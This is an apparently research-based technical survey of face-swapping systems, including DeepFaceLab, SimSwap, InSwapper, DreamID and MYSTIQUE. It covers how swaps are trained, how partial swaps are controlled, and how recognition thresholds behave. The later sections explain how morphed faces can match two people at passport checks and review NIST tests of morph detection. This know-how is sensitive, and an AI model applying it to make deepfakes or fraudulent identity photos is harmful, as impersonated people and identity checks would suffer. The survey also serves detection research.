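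The comb layout still needs a decoder for every source person. *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* lists a 2022 successor with the same layout, but its decoders produce a 3D shape and a surface texture instead of a flat picture.

### Swapping from one photograph

One-photo swappers drop the personal decoder. *FSGAN* (2019), an early example, explained that methods tied to one person typically needed thousands of pictures of that person's face. *One Shot Face Swapping on Megapixels* (2021) also criticized the time needed to train a model for each pair of faces, as well as Disney's separate decoders.

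*Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* describes how SimSwap, a widely used design from 2020, does without them:

1. A face-recognition network, trained beforehand, turns the source person's photograph into an identity embedding.
2. An encoder turns the target frame into a set of feature maps.
3. In the middle of the network, a series of blocks rescales and shifts each map by amounts computed from the embedding.
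4. A single decoder, the same for everyone, draws the face.

Step 3 changes the statistics of the maps, such as each feature's average strength, but mostly preserves their layout, which carries the pose and expression. Other designs repeat this adjustment at several stages of the decoder for finer control. Since identity is a separate list of numbers, a program can mix two people's lists in chosen proportions.

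Training such a network still faces the problem that matched pairs almost never exist. *DreamID* (Ye, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual workaround. When the source photograph and the target frame show different people, the loss measures only how close the finished face's embedding is to the source's. When they show the same person, the target frame is the correct result, so the loss can compare the finished face with it pixel by pixel.

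*MYSTIQUE* (Cheng, Hyde and colleagues, 2026) explains a side effect of the second kind of training. If both pictures show the same person, the network can succeed by copying the face straight from the target frame. During a swap, that frame shows somebody else, so a network that has learned to copy brings the target person's features into the result.

This leakage is strongest around the jaw. Cheng and colleagues tested it on rendered 3D characters, for which they knew exactly what a correct swap should look like. They scored how closely the finished jawline followed the target person's, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (a copy). Six of the eight earlier swappers in their main comparison scored between 0.78 and 0.95.

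### Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. In training, researchers add noise to real images and the network learns to predict that noise. For a face swap, the network also receives information about the source person's identity and the target frame, often with the face blanked out for the model to fill in.

Ye and colleagues found a way to create matched training pairs. They take two photographs of the same person, A1 and A2, and use an older one-photo swapper to put another person's face on A2. The altered picture serves as the target frame, A1 as the source photograph, and the original A2 as the correct output. The network therefore learns to reproduce a real photograph, and the older swapper's faults appear only in its input. The trained model, DreamID, kept pose and expression slightly better than the older swapper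 used to prepare its training pictures.

On a standard set of portrait photographs, DreamID scored 0.71 for likeness, measured as the similarity between the embeddings of the finished face and the source person's face. InSwapper, a popular one-photo program from the InsightFace project, scored 0.65 and SimSwap 0.55. The DreamID paper gives its speed as 0.6 seconds per picture, but according to its supplement, the main scores come from a slower setting that takes 1.3 seconds. The faster setting has the same likeness score and a slightly higher pose error, 2.31 against 2.20.

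Swapping faces in video is harder than in still images because the program has to draw the same person in every frame. *DreamID-V* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that image swappers applied frame by frame produce flicker and jitter. *VFace* (Baliah, Abeysinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports that diffusion models are especially prone to this because they generate each picture with some randomness. A shared-encoder model has no such randomness after training, so similar frames give similar faces.

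Baliah and colleagues leave an existing image swapper unchanged and stabilize its internal calculations. Early in generating each frame, the program measures how the picture moved since the previous frame, shifts the previous frame's internal features to match, and mixes them with the current frame's features in a 20:80 ratio. Guo and colleagues at ByteDance instead train a model on video. They use DreamID to put a stranger's face on the first and last frames of a real clip, then have a second model generate the frames between, following the movements of the original. As in DreamID, the real clip then serves as the correct answer in training.

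Their model still lost likeness in profile views and fast movement, so they added a training stage that gives harder frames more weight. The weight is roughly one divided by the likeness, so a frontal frame with a likeness of 0.70 gets a weight of about 1.4, and a profile frame with a likeness of 0.35 gets about 2.9.

MYSTIQUE, also from 2026, is designed for film work such as stunt doubles and reshoots. It accepts any number of photographs of the source person and was trained with 1 to 24. One of its defences against leakage closely resembles the random warp of the 2017 program. Cheng and colleagues distort the shape of the face in the picture that supplies the expression, moving its outline by up to 12%, but leave the correct answer undistorted, so the model is penalised in training for copying the shape. With this and similar measures, the jawline leak in their model fell from 0.82 to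 0.33.

### Comparing the approaches

The likeness column below gives the similarity between face-recognition embeddings, where higher means a closer match.

| Approach | Pictures of the source person | Training for each new person | Likeness | Stability over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-encoder models, including DF and LIAE | Hundreds to thousands | Hours to days | No comparable score | Steady, but trembles if landmarks shift |
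| Disney's comb (Naruniec and colleagues) | A recording of two to four minutes | About three days for two people | No comparable score | Steady after landmark correction |
| InSwapper | One | None | 0.65 to 0.73 | 98.55% in *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* |
| DreamID (Ye and colleagues) | One | None | 0.71 | Works on single pictures |
| DreamID-V (Guo and colleagues) | One | None | 0.55 in the test by Cheng and colleagues | Built for video |
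| MYSTIQUE (Cheng and colleagues) | 1 to 24 | None | 0.60 | Works on single pictures |

The largest of these tests is *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping*, which ran 14 programs on videos of 1,291 people. One measure is how often a face-recognition program, given the finished face, picks the right source person from all the candidates. InSwapper, listed as InsightFace, scored 96.92% and SimSwap 90%. One diffusion model reached 95.49% and another only 15.64%. Results got worse when one of the two people varied their pose, expression or lighting, with InSwapper falling from 96.92% to 95.14% and *FSGAN* from 65.08% to 43.74%.

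Likeness scores are not comparable between tests. InSwapper scored 0.73 in that survey, 0.65 in the DreamID paper and 0.715 in the MYSTIQUE paper. The scores can also mislead within a single test. Cheng and colleagues found that a real photograph of the source person scored 0.677, lower than InSwapper's swaps. When human raters compared two swaps with real photographs of the source person, they picked MYSTIQUE's as the better likeness over InSwapper's in 98% of trials, although MYSTIQUE scored only 0.601. Cheng and colleagues note that recognition networks respond little to face shape, and that the score favours programs trained with a similar network. However, the raters agreed with each other only moderately, and this test too was run by a system's own makers.

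The programs' stability scores barely differ. The survey measured how similar each frame of a clip is to the first frame and to the one before it. At full resolution, all 14 programs averaged between 96.99% and 98.55%, with InSwapper highest. Almost any clip that keeps the same general appearance scores high, and natural movement also lowers the score, so a flicker that annoys viewers may barely affect it. The survey gives no score for the original footage for comparison.

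General models need less computing than autoencoders once there are more than a few faces to insert. DreamID started from an existing image generator and trained for about three days on eight high-end processors, or 24 processor-days. Dolhansky and colleagues trained their autoencoders at a rate of one day per pair of faces, so the same processor time would cover 24 pairs. Once trained, DreamID can insert anyone's face. The comparison is rough because the processors differ and DreamID's figure leaves out the computing used to train the generator.

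### When training per person still pays

Nobody has properly compared the best one-photo swappers with a well-trained personal model. None of the 14 programs in the survey or the 12 methods that Cheng and colleagues tested trains on a single pair of people. *Few-Shot Head Swapping in the Wild* (2022) included DeepFaceLab, but with only 32 frames of the source person. DeepFaceLab animated the face poorly whenever none of those frames showed a pose similar to the target's. That is good evidence against personal training when pictures are few, but it doesn't show how the program performs with the large collections it was designed for, which can reach about 100,000 pictures according to Petrov and colleagues.

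The case for training per person therefore rests on film work and artists' choices. Disney's network swapped faces convincingly at 1024 by 1024 pixels, while DreamID works at 512 by 512 and MYSTIQUE's main results are at 256 by 256. Petrov and colleagues call DeepFaceLab the tool that visual-effects artists use most, though it is their own program. DeepFaceLab also accounted for most of the online deepfakes whose method researchers could identify in 2023. This shows what skilled makers preferred before the diffusion swappers described here.

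More photographs still help. When Cheng and colleagues raised the number from 1 to 24, MYSTIQUE's likeness score rose by 0.134, and the earlier one-photo programs gained between 0.059 and 0.109 when given an average of the same photographs. A single photograph shows only one pose, expression and kind of light, so the program has to guess the rest. Hours of footage of an actor provide far more material than 24 photographs, and training a decoder is still an established way to use all of it. For now, training on a particular person is therefore easiest to justify for long, high-resolution scenes, when the source person has been filmed extensively and there are several days for the work. MYSTIQUE weakens even this case, since it gains from extra photographs without training on the new person, and Netflix helped to develop it for productions with plenty of footage.

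## How can the degree of alteration be set?

The shared-encoder model cannot produce a face halfway between two people, because each person's appearance is stored in a separate decoder and mixing two latent codes changes little beyond pose, expression and lighting. For example, if a program averages the code for a frame of B with a closed mouth and the code for a picture of A laughing, A's decoder produces a picture of A with the mouth partly open. Some identity information does leak into the codes, so the face may also change slightly, but users cannot control that change.

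Users can make a partial swap in three ways. They can choose which region of the frame the program replaces, set how strongly it blends the new face over the old one, or change the face the network generates. The last is called latent control because it works on the numbers inside the network. The original model allows only the first two, though people can try to force latent control.

### Workarounds for the original model

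The simplest workaround is a cross-fade. The program runs B's frame through both decoders and mixes the two pictures pixel by pixel:

t · D_A(E(x_B)) + (1 − t) · D_B(E(x_B))

Here t runs from 0 (B's face) to 1 (A's face). B's decoder has learned to reproduce B, so the result is much the same as a partly transparent picture of A on top of the original frame. For example, a row of pixels might cross the edge of the jaw, with skin at a brightness of 0.8 and background at 0.2. A's jaw ends at pixel 50 and B's at pixel 54. With t at one half, pixels up to 50 stay at 0.8, pixels 51 to 54 become 0.5, and the rest are 0.2. The cross-fade therefore has two faint edges, whereas a person with a jaw between the two would have one sharp edge at pixel 52. The cross-fade looks better around the eyes, because alignment has already put them in nearly the same place.

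There is little reason to expect that averaging the weights of the two decoders would mix the two people, because a decoder's filters have no fixed order. In A's decoder, filter 1 might draw eyelids and filter 2 the shadow under the nose, while in B's decoder the roles are reversed. Each decoder works because its later layers have adapted to its own arrangement. In the average, each filter draws a mixture of eyelid and shadow, and the later layers can no longer separate the two. Two decoders that began from the same pre-trained weights would have more in common, so their average might be usable, but the result would depend on how the training happened to go.

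Stopping the training early mostly changes quality. A's decoder starts from random weights and learns to draw A, so an unfinished version gives a blurred A, not a mixture of A and B. Some one-photo swappers behave differently because they start from the target frame. *Smooth-Swap* (Kim, Lee and Zhang, 2021) describes a network that adds its output to the frame it receives, so early versions return something close to B. Even there, the swap was nearly complete after half of the 800,000 training steps. The distance between the embeddings of the swapped face and the source person was 101.9, against 101.7 at the end of training. The error in head pose was much larger at the halfway point, at 5.98 against 4.50.

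### Choosing the region and the opacity

A mask sets how large an area is altered. DeepFaceLab, by Petrov and colleagues, offers face regions of several sizes, from half the face to the whole face, and a tool that learns from a few examples to outline a particular person's face. In MYSTIQUE, by Cheng and colleagues, the mask determines what the model redraws. By default it covers the face, ears and neck, so the hair stays as filmed, and a wider mask lets the user change the hair as well. The mask excludes glasses frames and any hands or jewellery in front of the face, but the model still redraws the eyes behind clear lenses.

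The network swaps the face as completely as it can inside the mask, and the rest of the image stays the same. A narrow mask therefore produces a face that mixes two people, such as A's eyes and nose above B's jaw.

The shape of the mask can affect who appears in the result. If the mask follows the outline of B's face, the model can infer B's jawline from the edge of the hole it has to fill. Cheng and colleagues instead trained their model with masks that hid a random 95–99% of the picture in square blocks. These blocks reveal little about the face's outline, and the jawline leak fell from 0.82 to 0.54.

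Opacity works on the pixels after the network has finished. If m is the mask's value at a pixel, from 0 outside to 1 inside, and a is the opacity, then:

finished pixel = a·m · new + (1 − a·m) · old

With an opacity of 0.7, a new value of 0.80 and an old value of 0.60, a pixel in the middle of the face becomes 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.74. At the soft edge of the mask, where m is 0.5, a pixel with the same old and new values becomes 0.67. This is the same cross-fade as before, so it also produces double edges.

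Colour matching also makes the finished face look more like B, because it adjusts the new face to fit the scene. But skin tone is part of how a person looks, and Kim and colleagues count it as an advantage that their swaps take more of the source person's skin tone and hair colour. DeepFaceLab's colour transfer moves the skin tone the other way, towards B's. A "full" swap can therefore show the source person's skin tone in one program and B's in another.

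### The morph factor in DeepFaceLab's AMP model

DeepFaceLab's AMP model can generate faces that are a blend of two people, A and B, because both share its decoder. It has two intermediate blocks between the encoder and the decoder, one associated with A and one with B, and the user sets how much each contributes. LIAE also has two such blocks, but its swaps use only one of them.

To swap a frame of B, the program does the following:

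1. The encoder turns the frame into a short code.
2. Each block separately expands that code into a stack of small maps, which programmers call channels.
3. The program fills the first part of a new stack with channels from A's block and the rest with channels from B's block.
4. The decoder draws a face from the new stack.

If each block has n channels and the user sets the share to v, the program takes k = v × n channels from A's block, rounded down:

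mixed code = channels 1 to k from A's block ‖ channels k + 1 to n from B's block

AMP's code follows this rule. With 1,024 channels and a share of 0.25, channels 1 to 256 come from A's block and channels 257 to 1,024 from B's. A share of 0.3 gives 307.2, so the program takes 307 channels from A's block and 717 from B's. At a share of 0, the decoder receives only B's channels and rebuilds B, and at 1 it receives only A's. Each channel comes entirely from one block, so nothing is averaged. The user can change the share at any time without retraining.

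In the code, "morph factor" is a related number that applies during training. If it is one half, then for every picture of A the program fills 512 of the 1,024 channels, chosen at random, from A's block and the other 512 from B's block. The decoder has to rebuild A from that mixture. Pictures of B use B's block alone. Because the choice is random, the decoder has to learn to recognise A from whichever of A's channels it gets, which is probably why the user can later add them a few at a time.

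The blocks themselves may hold very little information about either person. In at least one public version of the source code, the line that would train the blocks is disabled, so training adjusts only the encoder and decoder, and the blocks keep their random starting weights. Each block then scrambles the same latent code in its own fixed way. The decoder learns to draw A from one scrambled version and B from the other, and most of what makes A look like A is still in the decoder's weights.

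This training doesn't define what a share of 0.25 or 0.75 should look like, because it never gives the decoder a correct in-between face. With a morph factor of one half, the decoder is also never trained on a code made entirely from A's block. It is trained on half-and-half codes, but always with A's face as the target, so a share of 0.5 may already give a face much closer to A than to B.

### Disney's tunable decoder

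Naruniec and colleagues at Disney gave each person a separate decoder, which leaves no shared place to mix identities. Disney's patent *Tunable models for changing faces in images* uses one encoder and one decoder for everyone. Each person has a small set of extra layers that produce scaling coefficients, which the decoder multiplies with its feature maps or adds to them. Switching to another person's coefficients makes the same decoder draw that person. According to the patent, identities can be mixed because there is only one decoder.

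A user can ask for 80% of one person and 20% of another. The program then takes a weighted average of the two people's coefficients. Suppose that, for one feature map, the first person's layers produce a scale of 1.5 and an offset of 0.2, and the second person's a scale of 0.5 and an offset of −0.3. The mixed values are:

scale = 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.3

offset = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.3) = 0.1

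If the map has a value of 2.0 at some point, the decoder changes it to 1.3 × 2.0 + 0.1 = 2.7.

At this layer, the result is the same as if the decoder had computed both people's values, 3.2 and 0.7, and averaged them in the same proportions. The results differ in later layers because those are nonlinear. Many networks, for example, replace negative values with zero. Averaging 3 and −1 equally and then applying this rule gives 1, while applying the rule first and then averaging gives 1.5. Differences like this build up through the decoder, so the finished picture is not the average of two pictures. The decoder can place one jawline between the two people's jawlines instead of drawing both faintly.

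The patented method leaves the earliest stages of the decoder unchanged because they set the broad layout of the face. The extra layers compute their coefficients from the decoder's output at an early stage, so the coefficients can change with the expression. Disney reports that using the output from one stage earlier tended to lose the pose and expression.

In a second version, everyone shares one set of layers, which takes a list with one entry per person. Setting one entry to 1 and the rest to 0 produces that person's face, while setting two entries to 0.8 and 0.2 produces a mixture of the two. In the patent, the same actor at two ages can count as two identities, as can an actor and a computer-generated character. A film-maker could therefore use the same control to make an actor look somewhat younger. The control works only for identities included in the training. As evidence, the patent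 shows five in-between faces with the same smile and head position, but it gives no measurements.

### Mixing identity embeddings

With a one-photo swapper, the obvious way to get an in-between face is to mix two people's lists of identity numbers. Vu, Do and colleagues (2022), in *Face Swapping as A Simple Arithmetic Operation*, set this out most plainly. Their method uses StyleGAN, a network that generates faces from a code of 18 lists of 512 numbers. They train a small network to split each code w into an identity part and a "style" part, which covers pose, expression, lighting and background:

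w = w_id + w_style

A full swap adds the source person's identity part to the target's style part. The formula also accepts several identities, each with a weight, as long as the weights add up to 1. If one of them is the target person's own identity, a partial swap with weight α simplifies to:

w_partial = w_target + α · (w_id, source − w_id, target)

The program starts from the target's code and moves a fraction α of the way along the difference between the two identities. It returns the target when α = 0 and the full swap when α = 1.

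Other generators have an identity embedding but no such neat sum, and there the designer has two choices to make. *Arc2Morph* (2026), a method for merging two people's faces into one picture, treats them separately and compares all four combinations. The mixing can happen in the embedding from the recognition network, or in the later code that the generator actually reads. And it can follow a straight line or an arc. Recognition networks usually put every embedding at the same distance from zero, like points on a globe. A straight line between two points cuts through the inside of the globe, while spherical interpolation follows the surface:

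mix = [sin((1 − t)θ) · e_B + sin(tθ) · e_A] / sin θ

Here θ is the angle between the two embeddings, and t is A's share. For two strangers θ is close to 90 degrees, so the straight-line midpoint is only 0.71 times as long as either embedding, though a program can stretch it back to full length. *Controllable Inversion of Black-Box Face Recognition Models via Diffusion* (2023), which generates faces from identity embeddings, found that the two ways of mixing performed similarly. Of the generators it compared, only its own gave realistic faces that changed smoothly from one person to the other. In another generator's output, expression, pose and background jumped from one picture to the next, even with the same random starting point.

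Newer generators often represent a face as a set of lists of numbers, called identity tokens, instead of a single embedding. In *Latent-Identity Tuning in Text-to-Image Personalization Models*, Garibi, Kamenetsky and colleagues (2026) mix two people's tokens along a straight line, with a weight between 0 and 1. They can also mix only some of the tokens, so a user can move the eyelids and eyebrows towards another person's and leave the rest. The effect resembles that of a mask, except that the network redraws the whole face to fit. To find the tokens for the lips, for example, they paste another person's lips crudely onto a photograph, encode it before and after, and note which tokens change most. About five such pairs are enough to get a stable set, which then works for everyone. Their generators make new pictures from a text description and do not insert a face into existing footage. Mixing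 all the tokens could also change the pose or layout of the picture, because the encoder had not fully separated these features from identity.

### Scaling identity up and down

Many recent generators also let the user turn the strength of a single identity up or down. This is easy to confuse with mixing, but it needs no second person. One method multiplies the identity signal by a scale before adding it to the generator's internal features, so a scale of 0 switches it off. Another is guidance. The generator makes one prediction with the identity input and one without, and then exaggerates the difference:

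result = without + s · (with − without)

If the two predictions for some value are 0.2 and 0.5, a guidance scale s of 4 gives 0.2 + 4 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 1.4, well above both. MYSTIQUE applies guidance separately to identity, expression and lighting, so in principle each has its own control.

Several of the clearest measurements come from programs that anonymise photographs by making a face less recognisable. *NullFace* (2025) multiplies the person's embedding by a negative number. The result's distance from the original face, measured with a separate recognition network, increased steadily across strengths of 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1.0. *Reverse Personalization* (2025) varied both the identity scale and the guidance. Recognition systems still matched most faces to their owners at an identity scale of 0, and matched fewer as the scale rose.

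Very strong guidance degrades the image. In *NullFace*, a guidance scale of 20 made the face differ more from the original but look less like a photograph. *Reverse Personalization* found the same tradeoff at extreme negative guidance, with lower scores on two measures of image quality.

The effect of a low setting depends on what other information about a face the generator has. If the generator still receives the target frame, weakening the source person's identity lets the target person show through. If a mask hides the original face, or the program draws from text alone, the generator may invent a face. Weakening the source person's identity is therefore not the same as strengthening the target person's. *Training for Identity, Inference for Controllability* (2025) generates pictures of a person from text, and its weights for two identity inputs also set a balance between likeness and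 how closely the picture follows the text. At fairly small weights, combining the two inputs improved likeness with little loss in how well the picture matched the text.

### Do equal steps give equal change?

They do not, and part of the reason is plain geometry. Suppose a generator were perfect, so that the finished face had exactly the embedding the user asked for. For two strangers with embeddings at 90 degrees, the similarity between the finished face and the source person A would be:

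| Share of A | Mixing along the arc | Mixing along a straight line, then restoring the length |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 25% | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 75% | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the arc, the first quarter of the range adds 0.38 to the similarity and the last quarter adds only 0.08. The angle changes evenly, so whether likeness changes evenly depends on whether we measure it by similarity or by angle.

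The embeddings also have gaps between people. Kim and colleagues explain that recognition networks learn to ignore differences between pictures of the same person, such as age or a change in weight. This helps them recognise people, but it removes the information needed for a gradual path from an old face to a young one, or from a round face to a narrow one. To test this, they took 64 pairs of photographs, marked nine evenly spaced points between the embeddings of each pair, and found the real photograph closest to each point. With ArcFace, a widely used recognition network, the nine points matched only 4.25 different photographs on average, because the same photograph was often closest to several points in a row. Their own network, trained to keep more of this information, averaged 5.13. That is a modest gain, since the number varied by more than one photograph from pair to pair.

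They also measured how far the midpoint lay from the nearest real face, as a share of the distance between the two people. It was 0.38 for ArcFace and 0.135 for their network. In a harder test, they averaged a generator's codes for two people, generated a face from the result, and measured how far its embedding lay from the midpoint. The gap was 0.80 for ArcFace and 0.67 for their network. The midpoint is only slightly more than half the full distance from either person, so on average it was nearer to both original people than to the generated face. Averaging a generator's codes may not produce a face that looks halfway between two people either, but the two methods clearly give different halfway points.

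The ends of the range are uneven as well. Kim and colleagues use a relative distance that fits the idea of a degree of alteration:

distance to source / (distance to source + distance to target)

One measure of how far a swap goes is 0 for a perfect likeness of the source person, 0.5 for a face equally far from both people, and 1 for the unchanged target. On videos from FaceForensics++, the original shared-encoder method scored 0.493, and the best two one-photo swappers, SimSwap and Smooth-Swap, scored 0.435. All were meant as full swaps, but by this measure they went only a little more than halfway. The FaceForensics++ swaps come from poorly trained models, as Petrov and colleagues complain, and recognition networks also respond to hair and other things that a swap leaves unchanged. Even so, setting a control to 100% gives only the most complete swap the program can make.

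A swapped face can also move away from the target person without getting closer to the source person. On their rendered characters, Cheng and colleagues measured the distance between each finished jawline and the correct one. Returning the target's face unchanged gave a distance of 0.128. DreamID-V and Face-Adapter, another one-photo swapper, copied less of the target's jaw than most programs did, but their jawlines were farther from the correct one than the unchanged face's, at 0.149 and 0.138. A single number for the degree of alteration cannot represent both how far a face has moved from the target and how close it has come to the source.

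### Why identity and attributes move together

During training, a one-photo swapper has to satisfy two demands that pull against each other. The finished face should resemble the source person, which means changing the target frame, and it should otherwise match the target frame, which means leaving it alone. *MotionSwap* (2025) describes the same opposition between its identity loss and the losses that preserve attributes. Kim and colleagues write the total as a weighted sum, leaving out a third term that keeps the picture realistic:

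L = λ_id · (1 − similarity to the source) + λ_chg · (squared pixel difference from the target)

The second term penalises every changed pixel, whether the change is wanted, such as a new jaw, or unwanted, such as a shift in expression. Nobody knows how to write a term that penalises only the unwanted changes. The penalty restricts changes to face shape most, because a different chin changes many pixels at once.

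The weight λ_id is another control over the degree of alteration, but it takes effect only when someone trains the model. Kim and colleagues trained versions with two weights and with two networks to judge identity. Lower is better in every column of results:

| Network judging identity | λ_id | Distance from the source person | Face-shape error | Expression error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theirs | 1 | 107.1 | 0.610 | 0.669 |
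| Theirs | 4 | 101.7 | 0.565 | 0.722 |
| ArcFace | 1 | 103.8 | 0.682 | 0.728 |
| ArcFace | 4 | 98.1 | 0.684 | 0.914 |

With both networks, putting more weight on identity brought the face closer to the source person but made the expression worse. With ArcFace, the face shape did not improve, and the recognition score got better through other changes, such as skin texture.

The same exchange appears between programs. Ren, Chen and colleagues, in *Reinforced Disentanglement for Face Swapping without Skip Connection*, call it a "seesaw-style game". They measured several swappers in the same way and compared each with FaceShifter, an influential one-photo design. A plus sign means better than FaceShifter:

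| Method | Identity | Pose | Expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| HifiFace | +5% | −7% | +0.3% |
| InfoSwap | +10% | −77% | −11% |
| SimSwap | −19% | +9% | +23% |
| FaceShifter without skip connections | +8% | −24% | −48% |

Every program that improved on identity did worse on pose, and the one that improved on pose and expression did worse on identity. Ren and colleagues attribute this to skip connections, which carry fine detail from the early layers of the encoder straight to the decoder. That detail includes hair and background, which a swap should keep, and the outline of the target's face, which it should not. The last row of the table supports this explanation, since removing the connections improved identity and made the other scores much worse. But skip connections are only one of several routes for leakage. The table lists SimSwap as having none, yet in the jawline test by Cheng and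 colleagues it followed the target's jaw more closely than any other program in the main comparison, with a leak of 0.95.

One design uses two encoders for the target frame, one for hair and background and the other for pose and expression. An extra network is trained to predict the target person's identity from the second encoder's output, and that encoder is trained to prevent it from doing so.

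Setting the degree of alteration is difficult partly because researchers disagree about what makes up a person's identity. Vu and colleagues treat face shape as a coarse feature with little effect on identity, and train their model to take it from the target person. Kim and colleagues call face shape a crucial part of identity and designed their model to change it. A half-swap would therefore change the jaw in Kim's model but leave it mostly the same in Vu's.

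The same problem arises with lighting in MYSTIQUE, a system designed to keep the controls separate. MYSTIQUE reads the light from a picture of the target person's face, which also shows the target's jaw. Without the lighting input, the jawline leak was 0.33 and the match to the scene's lighting was 0.66, where 1 is perfect. With it, the lighting score rose to 0.87, but the leak went back up to 0.60. Cheng and colleagues therefore generate each picture twice. The first pass omits the lighting input and produces a face of the right shape. The program then stretches the target's face to that shape and uses the result as the lighting input for the second pass. This reduced the leak to 0.34, with a lighting score of 0.83. Over the whole series of changes that reduced the leak, the error in head pose grew by about half a degree. Cheng and colleagues attribute part of this increase to the program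 that measures pose, which also responds to the shape of the face.

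## How much must a face change before it is taken for someone else's?

Face-recognition software takes a face for someone else's when a similarity score crosses a cut-off. People judge less consistently, and their judgments depend heavily on whether they know the person. A partial swap can also produce a face between the two identities that can pass for either person.

### The match threshold

A face-recognition program converts each photograph into an identity embedding and treats two photographs as the same person if the distance between their embeddings is below a threshold. dlib, the free software library that Petrov and colleagues used to score DeepFaceLab, produces embeddings of 128 numbers. According to the comments in dlib's example program `dnn_face_recognition_ex.cpp`, the network was trained to use a threshold of 0.6, but users can choose another.

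A stricter threshold accepts fewer strangers but rejects more people whose photograph is old or badly lit. According to *Arc2Morph*, the usual reference threshold for checking electronic passports accepts one stranger in 1,000.

A threshold is valid for only one network, and even then it depends on the pictures. Wang and Feng, in *DNN-based Face Detection And Recognition*, list thresholds for a network in OpenCV, another image-processing library. The cut-off is a distance of 1.128 on a standard set of news photographs, but 1.204 on a set that pairs pictures taken from different angles. A distance of 0.69 is therefore a clear match for that network and a non-match for dlib's. Many papers report similarity instead. For embeddings of length 1, the two are related by a simple formula:

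distance² = 2 − 2 × similarity

A distance of 1.128 therefore corresponds to a similarity of about 0.36.

### DeepFaceLab's identity scores

Petrov and colleagues also reported the dlib distance for each method in the comparison on FaceForensics++ videos. The 3D-model method in the table comes from *On Face Segmentation, Face Swapping, and Face Perception* (2017).

| Method | Identity distance | Against dlib's 0.6 |
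|---|---|---|
| Original method | 0.69 | No match |
| 3D-model method | 0.66 | No match |
| DF | 0.61 | Just misses |
| LIAE | 0.58 | Just matches |

Petrov and colleagues mark lower scores as better but never say which pictures dlib compared. It most likely compared each swapped frame with a picture of the source person. *FSGAN* used almost the same measures a year earlier, and its comparison picture was the view of the source person closest in head angle. Petrov and colleagues also write that their results show "source identities are preserved".

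However, it is not certain which pictures DeepFaceLab's test compared. The paper uses "source" in two opposite senses. Its introduction describes putting a source face onto the destination footage, but its account of the final stage describes putting a face from the destination's decoder into the source footage. *FSGAN* reports a distance of 0.38 for its own method and says that earlier methods preserved identity about as well. That distance is far below any in DeepFaceLab's table, so the two tests probably paired their pictures differently. And if dlib had compared each swap with the original frame, as the pose and expression measures did, LIAE would be expected to score lowest, because it keeps more of the target's face shape.

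On the likeliest reading, the original method's average swap does not match the source person, and DeepFaceLab's average swap is very close to the threshold for a match. The scores for DeepFaceLab's two models, LIAE and DF, are too close to conclude that LIAE succeeds and DF fails. They differ by 0.03, about the same as the spread that the paper gives for each score, and an average so close to the threshold implies that many frames fall on either side of it. The scores also barely change with realism. Petrov and colleagues tried larger networks, a GAN and the TrueFace mode, and every version of DF stayed at 0.61 and every version of LIAE at 0.58.

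### One picture, two people

A mixed face does not stop matching B at the moment it starts matching A. Suppose again that a perfect generator mixes two strangers, A and B, along the arc between their embeddings, which are 90 degrees apart. With Wang and Feng's similarity threshold of 0.363, the results are:

| Share of A | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Who matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 | B |
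| 10% | 0.16 | 0.99 | B |
| 30% | 0.45 | 0.89 | Both |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 | Both |
| 70% | 0.89 | 0.45 | Both |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.16 | A |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | A |

A mixture matches both people when A's share is between about 24% and 76%. Raising the threshold to 0.6 narrows the range to between 41% and 59%, and above 0.71 no mixture of these two people matches both. A threshold that high would also reject many pairs of photographs of the same person. Real generators don't quite reach the embedding they aim for, so the real range is less exact, but fraudsters still rely on mixed faces that match both people.

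A face morph is one photograph made from two people's faces so that it passes for either. According to Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, the main danger is a genuine passport that two people can use. This fraud is possible where applicants supply their own photographs. Nobody knows how common it is, and the known cases were discovered through ordinary border and immigration work.

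In the older way to make a morph, a program marks the same facial landmarks on both faces, moves them to positions in between, and then blends the skin. Because the jaws line up before blending, this largely avoids the double edges of a plain cross-fade. Newer methods mix the two people's codes inside a generator. *Arc2Morph* does this, taking the pose and expression from one of the two photographs and putting the result on a plain white background, as a passport office would expect.

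*Arc2Morph* tested its morphs on three commercial recognition systems, each set to accept one stranger in 1,000. On photographs of 200 real people, 98.7% of the morphs matched both contributors on all three systems. On computer-generated faces, 63.6% did, and three of the older landmark methods did better, the best reaching 74.0%. The paper suggests that artificial faces vary more from one picture of a "person" to the next, which makes any match harder. In a tougher version of that test, with ten further pictures of each person, 84.3% of the morphs matched all ten pictures of both people on all three systems. That result overstates how well the method works, because the generator behind *Arc2Morph* also produced the ten pictures.

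These rates are best read as an upper limit for half-swapped videos. Passport morphs are frontal, evenly lit and built to match two people, while a video frame may be blurred or in profile, and the video's maker may not want the target to be recognisable. However, a video contains thousands of frames, and one clear frame may be enough for a match.

### Official tests of morph detection

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested morph detectors since 2018. Some detectors examine only the suspect photograph. At a setting that wrongly flags 1% of genuine photographs, the best of these detect up to 100% of morphs from software they trained on, but well below 40% from software they have not seen. Others compare the suspect photograph with a second picture known to be genuine, such as one taken at a border gate. The best of those detect between 72% and 90%, whichever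 software made the morph. Ngan and Grother explain that they generalise better because they mostly compare identities instead of looking for the marks a particular program leaves.

NIST's *FATE MORPH* results page, last updated on 9 January 2026, ranks detectors at a stricter setting of three false alarms per 1,000 genuine photographs. At a workshop in May 2026, Ngan cited a leading two-picture detector that catches roughly 72% of morphs at one false alarm in 100, as reported in Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. She thought such detectors were nearly ready for use behind the scenes.

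Recognition systems themselves have made much less progress against morphs. Ngan showed that leading developers' systems make far fewer errors in recognising genuine people than they did seven years ago, but morphs fool them almost as easily as before. This is probably because developers have trained the systems to tolerate ageing, bad light and odd angles, so they can also tolerate a face that is half someone else's.

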